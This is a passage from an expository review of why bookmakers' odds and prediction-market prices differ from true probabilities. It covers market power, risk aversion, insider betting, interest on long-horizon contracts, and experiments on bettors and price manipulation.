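and the second term is tiny when π is a small fraction of W. In the example, the bookmaker gains £18,107 if the favourite wins and loses £24,721 if it does not. With capital of £10 million, the second term is equivalent to a cost of about £21, against an expected profit of £5,258.

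The best odds therefore hardly change. A log-maximising bookmaker acts like a profit-maximising one that gives slightly more weight to results that would leave it poorer. Here it would be poorer if the longshot won, so it offers 1.337 and 2.883 instead of 1.336 and 2.887. These odds normalise to a 68.3% chance for the favourite, which is slightly further from the bookmaker's own estimate.

### More bookmakers

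Price competition restores truthful odds if bookmakers care only about average profit. Suppose that each firm needs a fraction c of stakes to cover its costs and a normal profit. If a firm earns more than this on any outcome, rivals will offer better odds, until the odds on an outcome with probability p are (1 − c)/p. Normalising then recovers p exactly. This holds whatever customers' tastes are. If they love longshots, for example, a firm that exploits this taste will lose their business to another that pays slightly more.

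Competition also makes mistakes expensive for a bookmaker. In Whelan (2023), *Risk Aversion and Favourite-Longshot Bias in a Competitive Fixed-Odds Betting Market*, a bookmaker gives a 70% chance to a favourite whose true chance is 60%. Ignoring costs, it offers odds of 3.33 on the other team while its rivals offer 2.50. It attracts everyone who wants to back that team and pays winners a third too much. The firm can also see from the one-sided betting that its price may be wrong.

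Between monopoly and full competition, Whelan uses a Cournot model, named after the nineteenth-century economist who devised it. Each of N identical firms decides how much betting to accept, and the total determines the odds. Without running costs, the inverse odds x satisfy

x² = p(p + a + (N − 1)x)/N

which gives the monopoly formula when N = 1 and x = p when N is very large. For the match above, the results are as follows.

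| Bookmakers | Loss on favourite | Loss on longshot | Booksum | Normalised probability of favourite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.5% | 13.4% | 1.095 | 68.4% |
| 2 | 4.4% | 9.4% | 1.064 | 68.9% |
| 5 | 2.3% | 5.1% | 1.032 | 69.4% |
| 10 | 1.3% | 2.9% | 1.018 | 69.7% |

Hegarty and Whelan argue that European retail bookmakers behave more like a monopoly than their number suggests, because they compete through marketing and restrict customers who always take the best price.

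Montone looked for signs of market power in a 2012 survey of 82 online bookmakers. Expected returns averaged 5.8% and were about 0.17 percentage points higher for firms whose websites supported 50% more languages. This fits the theory if the number of languages indicates market share, but that measure is indirect and the effect is small.

The disagreement model predicts that when a football match's three outcomes are equally likely, the bookmaker should offer better value on the draw than on either team. Some customers will favour the home side and others the away side, but both groups will think the draw slightly less likely than it is. They disagree less about the draw than about either team, so the bookmaker has fewer optimists to exploit. Hegarty and Whelan (2026) report this pattern in *Market structure and prices in online betting markets*, and a general taste for risky bets would not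 produce it.

### Bookmakers that dislike risk

A risk-averse bookmaker might set odds so that it earns the same whatever happens, as bookmakers are often said to do, but one that cared only about average profit would not. Whelan shows that setting odds this way produces a favourite-longshot bias, even with free entry and full competition.

Suppose the favourite has an 80% chance, customers' estimates are spread evenly from 75% to 85%, and bookmakers need 5% of stakes for costs and profit. Competing risk-neutral bookmakers would offer odds of 1.19 on the favourite and 4.75 on the longshot. Customers will back the favourite only if they give it at least an 84.2% chance, which few do, but they will back the longshot if they give it at least 21.1%. Most of the money therefore goes on the longshot, and the bookmaker loses heavily if the longshot wins.

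A bookmaker can remove the risk by making the favourite's odds more generous and the longshot's less so, until it would pay out the same amount on either result. The table assumes 100 potential customers with £1 each and shows profit before running costs.

| | Risk-neutral odds | Risk-free odds |
|---|---|---|
| Odds on favourite | 1.19 | 1.23 |
| Odds on longshot | 4.75 | 4.18 |
| Customers backing favourite | 8 | 37 |
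| Customers backing longshot | 39 | 11 |
| Profit if favourite wins | £38 | £2.37 |
| Profit if longshot wins | −£140 | £2.37 |
| Normalised probability of favourite | 80% | 77.3% |

The risk-free odds are the ones that a betting pool with a 5% deduction would produce. Using typical estimates of risk aversion, Whelan finds that bookmakers would set odds about 93% of the way from the risk-neutral to the risk-free odds, which normalises to 77.5% in this example. Competition does not remove the bias, because a firm that offered slightly better odds on the longshot would attract all the longshot's backers, which would raise its risk by much more than its average profit.

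The size of this effect depends on how large the stakes are compared with the bookmaker's capital. Whelan applies the risk-aversion estimates to profit as a share of the stakes on a match. A value of 1 corresponds to logarithmic utility only if those stakes equal the firm's entire capital. If they are 1% of it, the appropriate value is 0.01, and the same calculation moves the odds only about 11% of the way, so they normalise to 79.7%, very close to the true probability. A firm that takes bets on many matches also has less reason to fear any one of them, because independent risks partly cancel out. Whelan argues instead that the results would be similar for such a firm, because the risks of separate matches are independent.

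Bookmakers may still be more cautious than their capital requires. In *Optimal Determination of Bookmakers' Betting Odds*, Fingleton and Waldron studied 1,696 Irish horse races from 1993 and concluded that the bookmakers were extremely risk-averse and balanced their books. Hegarty and Whelan suggest that retail bookmakers behave as if they dislike risk, while sharp bookmakers are roughly risk-neutral.

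Montone also found that margins were 1.4 percentage points higher in football and ice hockey, where bettors can back a draw, than in sports with only two outcomes, and he attributed the difference to risk aversion. More outcomes make profits more variable, so a risk-averse firm would charge more. However, a risk-neutral firm with market power might do the same. If outcomes are equally likely and optimists overestimate each one's probability by six percentage points, the market-power formula gives a margin of 5.8% for two outcomes and 8.6% for three.

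When Hegarty and Whelan added risk aversion to their monopoly model and adjusted the amount of disagreement to match the average margin, the model's predictions hardly changed. The two explanations are therefore difficult to separate using odds alone.

### Protection against better-informed bettors

A bookmaker may also shorten the odds on longshots because some customers know more than it does. If an insider backs a winner at 30/1, the bookmaker loses £30 for every £1 staked, compared with £3 at 3/1. The economist Hyun Song Shin developed this idea in several papers in the early 1990s.

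In Shin's 1992 model, a fraction z of the money comes from insiders who know the winner. Everyone else is certain of some outcome, and the share who pick each one equals its true probability p. The bookmaker chooses its odds subject to a limit on the booksum. When an outcome occurs, the firm must pay all the insiders and the share p of the other customers, so each unit of odds on that outcome costs it p(z + (1 − z)p) on average. Minimising the total payout gives

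inverse odds proportional to √(zp + (1 − z)p²)

With no insiders, the inverse odds are proportional to p, so normalising them recovers the bookmaker's estimate. If insiders stake 5% of the money, a favourite that the bookmaker gives a 70% chance has a normalised probability of 69.1%, and if they stake 10%, 68.2%.

Whelan (2023), in *How Does Inside Information Affect Sports Betting Odds?*, doubts that this model describes modern betting. His main objection is that it assumes ordinary customers ignore the odds, whereas real bettors respond to them strongly. For example, off-site betting doubled in the year after Britain replaced a tax on bettors with one on bookmakers' profits in 2001.

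In Shin's earlier 1991 model, customers do respond to the odds, but they disagree so widely that their beliefs have no connection with the true chances. Whelan shows that the number of insiders does not affect the ratio of the two teams' odds in this model, and that disagreement among the other customers produces the entire favourite-longshot bias. Researchers often cite the model, however, as showing that insiders cause the bias.

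When Whelan gave the ordinary customers more realistic beliefs, insiders had only a very small effect. For a team with a 60% chance, raising insiders' share of the money from nothing to 10% changed the ratio of the favourite's odds to the longshot's from 0.682 to 0.685. With 5% of the money coming from insiders, however, a bookmaker could make a profit only on matches where the favourite's chance exceeded 85%.

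These models also complicate efforts to infer the amount of insider betting from odds. The first example has no insiders, but if we assume that bookmakers make no profit and apply Shin's 1992 formula to its monopoly odds of 1.336 and 2.887, we infer that insiders stake 9.6% of the money. The same calculation gives the favourite a 70.1% chance, which is almost right, even though it adjusts for insider betting that isn't there. *On Estimates of Insider Trading in Sports Betting* (Whelan, 2025) finds that such estimates tend to be positive even without insiders, and probably vary with costs and competition. Fingleton and Waldron estimated insiders' share of Irish betting at between 3.1% and 3.7%, but acknowledged that they could not distinguish inside information from operating costs.

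*Parimutuel versus Fixed-Odds Markets* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2005) offers an explanation that does not depend on market power. In its model of a two-horse race, bookmakers compete until they expect no profit on either horse. Some customers have private but imperfect information, and others stake a fixed amount on each horse whatever the odds.

A bookmaker in this market has to consider what it means that someone wants to back a horse. Informed customers are more likely to back the winner, so each bet is evidence that the horse will win. To break even, the firm must set the inverse odds equal to the horse's chance of winning given that a customer has just bet on it. If its estimate beforehand was q, then

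inverse odds = kq / (kq + 1 − q)

where k is greater than 1 and is the same for both horses. It rises with the amount that informed customers can stake relative to the others. In one of their examples, k = √(1 + N/A), where N is the most that informed customers can stake and A is what the others stake on each horse. If N is half of A, a 70% favourite has inverse odds of 74.1% and its rival 34.4%. The favourite's normalised probability is 68.3%, almost the same as under the monopolist. Here the odds do correspond to the bookmaker's honest estimate, but only of the chance after a bet has arrived.

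The model has the same weakness as Shin's 1992 model, since it assumes that uninformed customers will bet at any odds. If those customers were sensitive to the odds, the firm would lose some of them by setting odds that protect it against insiders.

### What should happen as competition grows

The theories predict different effects of competition, which makes it possible to test them.

| Source of the bias | Prediction as competition grows |
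|---|---|
| Market power | Losses fall toward running costs and the bias disappears |
| Bookmakers' risk aversion | The bias survives free entry, as long as the firms remain risk-averse |
| Insiders, in Shin's 1992 model | The booksum falls, but normalised probabilities stay the same |
| Insiders, in Ottaviani and Sørensen's model | The bias survives full competition and depends on the amount of informed betting |

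The first prediction has some support from Asian handicap betting, a highly competitive market in which bookmakers give the weaker football team a head start in goals. Hegarty and Whelan found no favourite-longshot bias in this market, but did find it in ordinary odds on the same matches. The theories are compatible, and inside information could still matter in horse racing even if it hardly affects top-level football.

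### Setting odds for profit and setting them to learn

Zhu, Soen and colleagues (2024), in *Online Learning in Betting Markets*, a machine-learning paper, compare a bookmaker that wants profit with a prediction market that wants to discover what bettors believe. Both face customers who make Kelly bets. If the bookmaker charges no margin, it expects a profit only when its price lies strictly between its own estimate, g, and the customers' average belief, m. The most profitable price is

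√(gm) / (√(gm) + √((1 − g)(1 − m)))

If a bookmaker puts the probability of an outcome at 70% and its customers put it at 60% on average, the bookmaker maximizes its expected profit by setting a price of 65.2%. It then expects to earn about 1.1% of its customers' wealth. If the bookmaker agrees with its customers on average, its best price is their shared estimate. The price works as a forecast in that case, but the expected profit is zero, so a profit-seeking bookmaker has no reason to want such agreement.

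With a margin, the bookmaker can profit even from customers who agree with it on average. In one example, the bookmaker and the average customer both give one side a 50% chance of winning. Half the customers have beliefs spread evenly between 50% and 100%, and the other half between 15% and 35%. The most profitable odds have a booksum of 1.34 and normalise to 52.7% rather than 50%.

Zhu and colleagues also designed profit-seeking algorithms that adjust prices after every bet. They simulated 100,000 bettors and compared the no-margin version with a standard pricing rule for prediction markets. The standard rule's prices settled close to the bettors' average belief, while the profit-seeking algorithm's prices settled between that average and the bookmaker's own estimate. Both methods used the same kind of bets, but the profit-seeking algorithm used them to estimate what customers would pay.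 The bookmaker supplied its estimate of the event's probability at the start, and the algorithm never revised it. A sharp bookmaker does revise its estimate when well-informed customers bet, so its odds may follow their knowledge more closely than this model implies.

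## Theory: how disagreement, risk and waiting time separate market prices from probabilities

No firm sets the odds on an exchange for its own profit, which removes the main reason that bookmakers' odds differ from their estimates. Exchange prices can still differ from probabilities, because they depend on how much each trader stakes as well as on what each trader believes. Polymarket, one of the two largest prediction markets, told its users in 2024 that its prices "represent the current probability" of an event. *Application of the Kelly Criterion to Prediction Markets* (Meister, 2024) quotes this as an example of a popular mistake.

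Prediction markets pair each Yes contract with a No contract, which pays $1 if the event does not happen. Together the two contracts always pay $1, so their prices add up to $1, ignoring fees. Someone who pays 70 cents for a Yes contract is betting against someone who pays 30 cents for a No contract.

### When traders stake everything

The economist Manski (2006), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, asked what the price reveals about traders' beliefs if they are risk-neutral and have limited budgets. Suppose that everyone has $1 to bet and the price of Yes is B. Anyone who thinks the event likelier than B spends the whole dollar on Yes and gets 1/B contracts. Everyone else spends it on No and gets 1/(1 − B) contracts. If a share s of the traders buy Yes, the numbers of contracts on the two sides match when

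s/B = (1 − s)/(1 − B)

which gives s = B. The price equals the share of traders whose belief exceeds it. If budgets differ but are unrelated to beliefs, the result is the same, and otherwise it holds for the share of dollars instead of the share of traders.

At a price of 0.70, then, 70% of traders think the event has more than a 70% chance. How much more makes no difference to the price, as with Anna and Ben when they staked everything. If all of them are certain that the event will happen, and the other 30% of traders put its chance just below 70%, the average belief is about

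0.70 × 1 + 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.91

If instead the 70% who buy Yes put the chance just above 70%, and the rest think the event impossible, the average belief is about 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49. A price of 0.70 is consistent with any average between 0.49 and 0.91. In general, at a price of B, the average lies between B² and 2B − B². That range is 25% to 75% at a price of 0.50, but only about 90% to 99.8% at 0.95.

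These extreme cases require unusual sets of opinions, but the price can also differ from the average belief when opinions are ordinary. In the earlier example of risk-free odds, customers' beliefs about the favourite's chance were spread evenly from 75% to 85%, with an average of 80%. Risk-neutral traders with those beliefs produce the same price of 77.3%, because 77.3% of them believe the favourite's chance is higher than that. In 1977 the economist Mukhtar Ali found the same condition for betting pools, that the price equals the share of bettors whose beliefs are above it, and suggested that it might explain the favourite-longshot bias at racetracks.

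Manski showed that if traders learn from the price by moving their beliefs only part of the way toward it, the price stays the same, because nobody switches between buying and selling. The average belief, however, moves closer to the price. If everyone in the 91% example moved halfway, the average would fall to about 80% while the price stayed at 70 cents.

An early response on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, *More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004), said that nobody had claimed the price was the average belief. It said that supporters of prediction markets claim the price is a good predictor, perhaps the best, and that Manski had not offered a better one. This is a fair defence of the claim that no public forecast is better. An outsider who sees only the price cannot calculate the average belief, and a trader who knew it, and knew it was more accurate, could profit by buying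 the 80% favourite at 77.3 cents. But Manski's argument refutes a common reason for trusting the price, that it must be the average of what traders think.

### How large the gap is likely to be

Traders who dislike risk do not stake everything on a small difference of opinion. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, replied to Manski by letting traders choose how much to bet. If all traders have logarithmic utility, like the Kelly bettors discussed earlier, the price equals their wealth-weighted average belief. For other traders, the relationship between price and beliefs depends on relative risk aversion, which is 0 for a trader who cares only about average profit, 1 for one with logarithmic utility, and higher for more cautious traders.

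Even mild caution removes most of the gap in the example above. When beliefs are spread evenly from 75% to 85%, the price is about 79.8 cents if relative risk aversion is 0.5 and about 80.1 cents if it is 2. Wolfers and Zitzewitz found that when beliefs spanned ten percentage points, the price was typically within one point of the average belief. The gaps were larger when traders disagreed more, and for events that were almost certain or almost impossible. Gjerstad independently reached similar conclusions in *Risk Aversion, Beliefs, and Prediction Market Equilibrium* (2004). With relative risk aversion between 0.68 and 0.97, the price stayed within 0.8 cents of the average belief, even though beliefs ranged over 60 points or more, with most near the middle.

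Wolfers and Zitzewitz also applied their model to the 2004 US presidential election. On the eve of the vote, a contract on George W. Bush's re-election cost 55 cents, and polls suggested that 62% of the public thought Bush was more likely to win. If traders held the same range of opinions as the public, and those opinions followed a bell curve, these two figures imply an average belief about Bush's chance of winning.

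| Traders' relative risk aversion | Implied average belief in a Bush win |
|---|---|
| Close to 0 (stake everything) | 57.8% |
| 1/3 | 56.0% |
| 1 (logarithmic utility) | 55.0% |
| 3 | 54.6% |
| 20 | 54.4% |

The largest gap is under three points. This is a favourable case, however, because an average near 50% leaves little room for bias.

A free American football contest provided a more direct test. Players gave a probability for each result and were scored in a way that rewarded honest answers. Wolfers and Zitzewitz compared about 1.4 million of these forecasts with prediction-market prices for the same games and found that prices were generally close to the average forecast. Where they differed, prices were further from 50%, whereas Manski's model usually predicts prices closer to 50%. However, the contestants were not the people trading, and the comparison left out the roughly 40% of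 players who often gave a team a 0% or 100% chance. The football data fitted a relative risk aversion of about 5, while a similar comparison using stock options fitted 1 or 2, so neither estimate reliably measures traders' caution.

*Prediction Market Bias under Risk Aversion and Heterogeneous Beliefs* (He and Treich, 2017) shows that when traders have the same wealth and the same attitude to risk, the price equals their average belief for every possible set of beliefs if and only if their utility is logarithmic. Meister argues that the price can be far from the average belief even with logarithmic utility, but the example behind this claim matches the money staked on each side instead of the number of contracts. If the number of contracts is matched, the price equals the average belief.

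When beliefs are symmetric around their average, traders with relative risk aversion below 1 produce a favourite-longshot bias, and traders with relative risk aversion above 1 produce the reverse. This rule can fail when beliefs are asymmetric. In one of He and Treich's examples, traders have relative risk aversion of 0.5. Three quarters of them give an event a 10% chance, and the rest give it 90%. The average belief is 30%, but the price is 27.2 cents, so the longshot is underpriced, although the rule predicts that it would be overpriced.

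With more than two outcomes, a price can differ from a probability even when everyone agrees on that probability. Suppose two traders both give a football match a 30% chance of ending in a draw. One gives the home side 50% and the away side 20%, and the other does the opposite. If the amount each is willing to risk does not depend on wealth, the draw costs 32.2 cents under He and Treich's formula. The traders' disagreement about the teams lowers the combined price of a home or away win, which raises the price of the draw. If the exchange offered only "draw" and "no draw", the draw would cost 30 cents.

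In most of these cases the gap is a percentage point or two, which matters little for a football match or a close election. Manski's assumptions may still describe some bettors well. Someone who deposits $100 to bet on an election and doesn't plan to add more might well put it all on one candidate.

### Events that change traders' wealth

The analysis so far assumes that the event affects traders only through their bets. People also lose jobs and savings in a recession, so a contract that pays out in one is partly insurance, and they may pay more for it than it returns on average.

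Suppose that every trader gives an event probability p, and that an extra dollar is worth v times as much to them if it happens as if it does not. Buying a Yes contract at a price of π brings a gain of 1 − π dollars, each worth v, with probability p. It brings a loss of π dollars with probability 1 − p. Traders are indifferent between buying and selling when

pv(1 − π) = (1 − p)π

and solving for the price gives

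π = pv / (pv + 1 − p)

If an event has a 20% chance and money is worth 1.25 times as much when it happens as when it doesn't, the price is 0.25/1.05, or 23.8 cents. He and Treich's model gives the same price for traders with logarithmic utility who would lose 20% of their wealth if the event happened, since an extra dollar would then be worth 1/0.8, or 1.25, times as much to them. The price is 3.8 points above the probability because it includes a risk premium, even though everybody knows the probability.

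The person on the other side of the trade pays 76.2 cents for a No contract that returns 80 cents on average, a profit of 5%. That profit is only just enough to make traders accept a contract that loses exactly when they are already poorer, so it is not the opportunity for an informed bettor that it appears to be. For an event that makes traders richer, the price is below the probability. If a boom with a 20% chance would raise everyone's wealth by 25%, a Yes contract would trade at 16.7 cents.

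Finance researchers would call the 23.8% a risk-neutral probability, meaning the probability at which the price would be fair to someone indifferent to risk. *Toward Black Scholes for Prediction Markets* (2025) interprets contract prices this way. A risk-neutral probability equals the ordinary one only if there is no risk premium.

The risk premium on a football match should be tiny, because hardly anyone's wealth depends on the result. The few people with money at stake, such as a sponsor who owes a bonus, can pass the risk to thousands of unaffected traders. If a result cost the average trader 0.1% of their wealth, a 20% chance would be priced at 20.02 cents.

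A recession or a major war would make most traders poorer at once, so few people could sell insurance against it cheaply. *The Shape of Macroeconomic Beliefs* (2026) therefore treats the prices of economic-data contracts on the exchange Kalshi as a mixture of information, beliefs and attitudes to risk. Elections are harder to classify, because one candidate's victory may help some traders and hurt others. In He and Treich's model with logarithmic utility, these gains and losses have no net effect on the price if they average zero and are unrelated to traders' beliefs. They would affect the price if most traders owned shares and expected one candidate to be bad for the stock market.

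All of this assumes that traders consider a contract alongside the rest of their finances. Investors who use prediction markets to protect a portfolio do so by definition, but someone who bets $50 on a recession for fun probably does not.

### Money tied up until the result

Prediction-market traders pay for a contract in full when they buy it, and they may wait years for the result. Suppose an event two years away has a price of 5 cents and a true chance of 2%. A well-informed trader could buy No for 95 cents and receive $1 with a probability of 98%, an expected return of 3.2%. A savings account paying 4% a year would return 8.2% over the same period with no risk. The trader therefore does better to keep the money in savings, even though the price is too high. The price could rise to about 9.4 cents before buying No offered the higher expected return.

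Forgone interest has the same effect as a bookmaker's margin. Let R be what $1 in savings grows to by the time the contract pays out. Neither side of the contract offers a better average return than savings when the true probability lies between 1 − R(1 − π) and Rπ. This interval is as wide as the interest forgone, R − 1, just as the interval for a bookmaker's odds was as wide as the margin. Over two years at 4% annual interest, a price of 50 cents is consistent with any probability from 45.9% to 54.1%, and a price of 5 cents with any from zero to 5.4%.

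Long waits affect the two sides of a contract unequally. When Yes trades at 20 cents, a two-cent error offers a 10% return to traders who buy Yes because the price is too low, but only 2.5% to traders who buy No because it is too high, since No costs four times as much. Traders will therefore correct a longshot that is too cheap sooner than one that is too expensive. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) describes an earlier model by the economist Antweiler, which predicts from this difference that prices will drift toward 50%, and by more the longer the wait.

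Exchanges can reduce the problem by paying interest on open bets. Kalshi began doing so in October 2024 and was paying 3.25% in early 2026. Polymarket followed in September 2025 for some long-running markets, and was paying 4% in early 2026. In the two-year example, 4% interest would give the trader about as much as a savings account, on top of the expected profit of 3.2%. That might not be enough for someone who could earn 10% a year on shares, and it does not remove the risk of losing the bet.

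Few long-running markets have finished since these payments began, so Maresca tested the idea in 400 simulated markets. In each market, ten AI traders running on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had $10,000 apiece and could bet on an event or invest elsewhere. The event's true probability was 5% or 95%, and each trader received a different, imperfect sample of evidence about it. Maresca varied whether the event was four days or two years away, and whether open bets earned interest.

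| | Four days, no interest | Two years, no interest | Two years, with interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error of the final price | 2.0 points | 2.8 points | 2.1 points |
| Share of wealth in the market | 75% | 17% | 62% |

The longer wait added 0.72 points to the average error, and interest removed about 83% of that increase. The gap between the price and the traders' stated beliefs grew by a similar amount, so they could see errors that they were not correcting. An extension of Antweiler's model to this set-up had predicted an error of about six points. The effect may not be this small on real exchanges, because all of the simulated traders had good evidence and none had a taste for longshots, so little pushed the price away from the truth.

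### Separating these effects from plain error

Suppose events priced at 24 cents happen only 20% of the time. Traders may have misjudged the chances, or they may have known them and paid a risk premium. Prices and results alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

Waiting time is the easiest effect to isolate, because some contracts stay open when their outcome is hardly in doubt. Polymarket ran a market on whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025, and for months the No contract cost about 96 cents. A buyer would have earned about 4.2% for waiting most of a year, roughly what the money could have earned elsewhere. In *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, Gebele and Matthes (2026) used such contracts to estimate how much traders discount a payment for each length of delay. They selected markets in which one side had stayed at 90 cents or more for at least a week and had not later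 collapsed. They estimated the discount from the highest prices at each delay, and it averaged between 3.1% and 6.9% a year depending on how they defined "highest".

They then checked how much of the apparent error in prices this discount could explain. Among contracts costing at least 90 cents, each additional year of waiting lowered the price by about six cents relative to the average payout. Correcting for the discount reduced this effect to between 0.8 and 3.2 cents, so delay accounted for 48% to 88% of the pattern. The result was similar when they estimated the discount from one set of events and applied it to others.

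The upper figure may be too high, since any real doubt about the outcome inflates the estimated discount. Excluding markets where the favourite later collapsed may also exaggerate the original error, because it removes many of the favourites that lost. The most convincing cases are contracts that have not yet paid out although the result is public. Traders sometimes sell these for 99.9 cents to get their money a few hours early, so that price does not reflect error about the event.

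Gebele and Matthes describe the price as the probability multiplied by a discount, but this cannot be true of both contracts in a market, because the two prices add up to $1. If delay lowers the price of a near-certain No contract by four cents, it raises the price of the Yes contract by four cents. A reader who treats the Yes price as a probability will then infer a 4% chance of an event that almost no trader expects.

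Differences between markets provide another test. In a race between three candidates, a No contract on A and another on B together pay $1 if A or B wins and $2 if C wins, the same as $1 in cash plus a Yes contract on C. Polymarket lets traders make this swap immediately in some of its markets, so they get the dollar without waiting for the result. Gebele and Matthes found that near-certain contracts cost closer to $1 in these markets, and generally more so when there were more candidates, as the theory predicts. Near-certain contracts also tended to cost closer to $1 on Kalshi, which pays interest, but Kalshi also has different users and fees from Polymarket.

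Researchers can measure the effect of disagreement if they can learn what traders believe. Gjerstad proposed experiments that would record each trader's beliefs and attitude to risk, so that researchers could use them to predict the price and compare that prediction with the actual price. The remaining difference between the average belief and how often the event happens would be error in the beliefs.

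Risk premia are much harder to separate from error. A researcher would need results from about 440 independent events to distinguish a true rate of 20% from a price of 23.8 cents with reasonable confidence, and recessions and wars are too rare for that. Comparing market prices with those of financial options does not solve the problem, because option prices include risk premia too. *Do Prediction Markets Match Option Prices?* (2026) compared Polymarket's contracts on the price of Bitcoin with options and found that unlikely outcomes were relatively more expensive on Polymarket. Possible explanations include bettors' taste for longshots, the cost of moving money between the two markets, and a difference in their risk premia.

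A more promising approach is to compare unlikely events that would make traders poorer with equally unlikely events that would make them richer. A taste for longshots, or a long wait, would raise the price of both. A risk premium would raise the price of the first and lower the price of the second.

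## Experiments on bettors and betting markets

Past prices and results rarely show why a price was wrong, because beliefs, money and information all change at once. An experimenter can change one of these and hold the others fixed, and researchers have done this with football fans, laboratory betting pools, racetracks and online prediction markets.

### Betting against a distorted spread

American point spreads are accurate, and many people credit the bettors. They think a bookmaker moves the spread until the money on the two sides balances, which makes the final spread the crowd's forecast. *Intuitive Biases in Choice Versus Estimation* (Simmons, Nelson and colleagues, 2011) tested whether fans' bets could produce accurate spreads in this way. Over a full National Football League season, fans bet more than $20,000 on games whose spreads the researchers had raised so that a bet on the favourite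 would usually lose.

If a team is likely to win by about 6 points and the posted spread is 9, a bet on the underdog wins more than half the time, so a wise crowd would take it. *Does the wisdom of crowds prevail when betting on football?* (2010), a press release from the University of Chicago, reports that fans predicted the favourite 89% of the time. When the researchers warned bettors that they had increased the spreads, the figure fell only to 83%. The bias grew over the season, even as fans gained experience. Simmons and colleagues suggest that fans explained their wins and losses in ways that reinforced their trust in intuition.

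When the researchers asked the fans to estimate the margin of victory instead of choosing a side, the fans' estimates were unbiased, and comparing them with the distorted spreads produced far better picks. In Data Colada's *How To Win A Football Prediction Contest*, Simmons explains that bettors first ignore the spread and answer an easier question, which team will win, and then rarely revise that first impression.

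The fans therefore did not bet according to what they knew. Kelly's gambler and Manski's traders compare their own probability with the price, but most of these fans seem not to have done so. A bookmaker trying to balance the money on each side would have raised the spreads even further from the fans' own estimates of the margin. If ordinary bettors behave like this, the accuracy of real spreads must come from bookmakers or from a better-informed minority of customers.

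Such customers also give a bookmaker a reason to shade the spread. Suppose 80% of the money goes on the favourite whatever the spread, at odds of 1.909 on both sides. With a fair spread, the bookmaker keeps 4.5% of stakes on average. If it raises the spread until the favourite covers only 47.6% of the time, it keeps 7.3%, and an informed bettor who backs every underdog breaks even. The experiment cannot show whether bookmakers do this, although bettors at real bookmakers also tend to back favourites.

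### Gathering scattered information

A market may also have to combine facts known to different bettors. For example, six bettors in a seven-horse race might each know a different horse that cannot win, so that together they could identify the winner. If each of them ignores the odds and spreads $6 equally over the six remaining horses, the winner attracts $6 and every other horse $5. The winner's normalised probability is then only 16.7%, although the bettors' combined knowledge makes its win certain. To produce more accurate odds, they have to learn from one another's bets.

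In a laboratory, the experimenter knows what each person was told and can calculate what the odds would be if everyone had all the information. Plott, Wit and Yang (2003), in *Parimutuel betting markets as information aggregation devices*, tested pool betting this way in a simpler and a harder setting. They found that the betting combined some of the bettors' information in both, though the amount depended on the baseline they used. In the simpler setting, the results best fitted a model in which people bet as if they had worked out what the others knew. In the harder one, a model in which people used only their own information was more accurate.

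Bluffing and waiting both made the odds less informative. Waiting makes sense in a pool because all winning bets are paid at the final odds, so betting early can reveal information without securing better odds.

Plott and colleagues thought their results paradoxical because the odds seemed to contain everyone's information while the bettors seemed to use only their own. The original data were later lost, so Kálovcová and Ortmann repeated the experiment in *Understanding the Plott-Wit-Yang Paradox* (2009). They attribute the paradox to analysing the market's totals instead of each person's bets.

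The evidence for exchanges is weaker than it once looked. In 1988 Plott and Sunder reported that trading in laboratory markets combined scattered information well, and economists have often relied on that result. Corgnet, Deck and colleagues ran a direct replication in *Reconsidering Rational Expectations and the Aggregation of Diverse Information*. They did not find the same strong evidence and called information aggregation fragile.

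Small changes to the procedure can make a large difference to the accuracy of the odds. In *Information Aggregation and Beliefs in Experimental Parimutuel Betting Markets*, groups of eight people with private information bet in turn. The odds were more accurate when the bettors also had to state the probability of each outcome. This resembles what happened when football fans estimated margins. Having eight onlookers state probabilities did not produce the same improvement.

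Two groups of experimenters have eliminated the favourite-longshot bias in their experiments, but they explain it differently. *The Longshot Bias Is a Context Effect* attributes the bias to the way bets are usually presented, which makes payoffs easier to compare than probabilities. The bias disappeared when people considered each bet in isolation. In *Design Improved Parimutuel-type Information Aggregation Mechanisms*, Axelrod, Kulick and colleagues changed two rules of a betting pool and concluded that the bias came from betting that had not yet stabilised, not from bettors' psychology. Both explanations could be right, since choosing from a list of payoffs is a different problem from guessing what other bettors know.

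### Pushing prices on purpose

If informed bettors correct mistakes, a price that someone moves for no good reason should return to where it was. Camerer (1998), in *Can Asset Markets Be Manipulated?*, placed bets of $500 and $1,000 at racetracks, cancelled them, and compared each horse with another that had similar odds before the bet. The bets visibly moved the odds. They also tended slightly to attract other people's money to the horse, but the net effect was close to zero and statistically insignificant.

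Camerer (1996), an earlier version of the paper, concluded that bettors did not mistake the bets for information. The published version instead suggests that some did and others did not, and that their reactions roughly cancelled out.

Camerer cancelled his bets, which removed their direct effect on the pool, so his trial mainly tested whether other bettors would follow a large stake. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, did not cancel theirs. They used Manifold, where people trade in a play currency called Mana and an automatic pricing formula takes the other side of each trade. Between December 2023 and April 2024, they randomly assigned 817 markets to three groups. They bought Yes in the first group until the price rose by 5 percentage points, bought No in the second until it fell by 5 points, and did not trade in the third.

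| Time after the trade | Gap between the Yes and No groups | Share of the shock reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 10 points | 0% |
| 1 week | 7.5 points | 25% |
| 30 days | 6.9 points | 31% |
| 60 days | 5.6 points | 44% |

The 60-day estimate has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3 to 8 points. By comparison, the effect of Camerer's bets, which he cancelled after about 12 minutes, seems to have vanished within about 20 minutes.

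Prices recovered faster in markets with more traders. After a week, traders had reversed 33% of the shock in markets with at least the median number of traders and 17% in the others. They had reversed 47% in markets whose question also appeared on the forecasting site Metaculus, where traders could check the price against an outside estimate, and 23% in the rest, though that difference was significant only at the 10% level.

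A price can stay wrong even if the manipulator fools nobody. Rasooly and Rozzi simulated 11 equally rich traders with logarithmic utility, whose beliefs ranged evenly from 0% to 100%. After an outsider pushed the price from 50% to 55%, their trades reversed only about 40% of the change. They thought the new price was too high, but they disliked risk and had limited money, so they did not bet enough to restore the old one. When the researchers made the traders adopt the market price as their own belief, their trades reversed none of the change.

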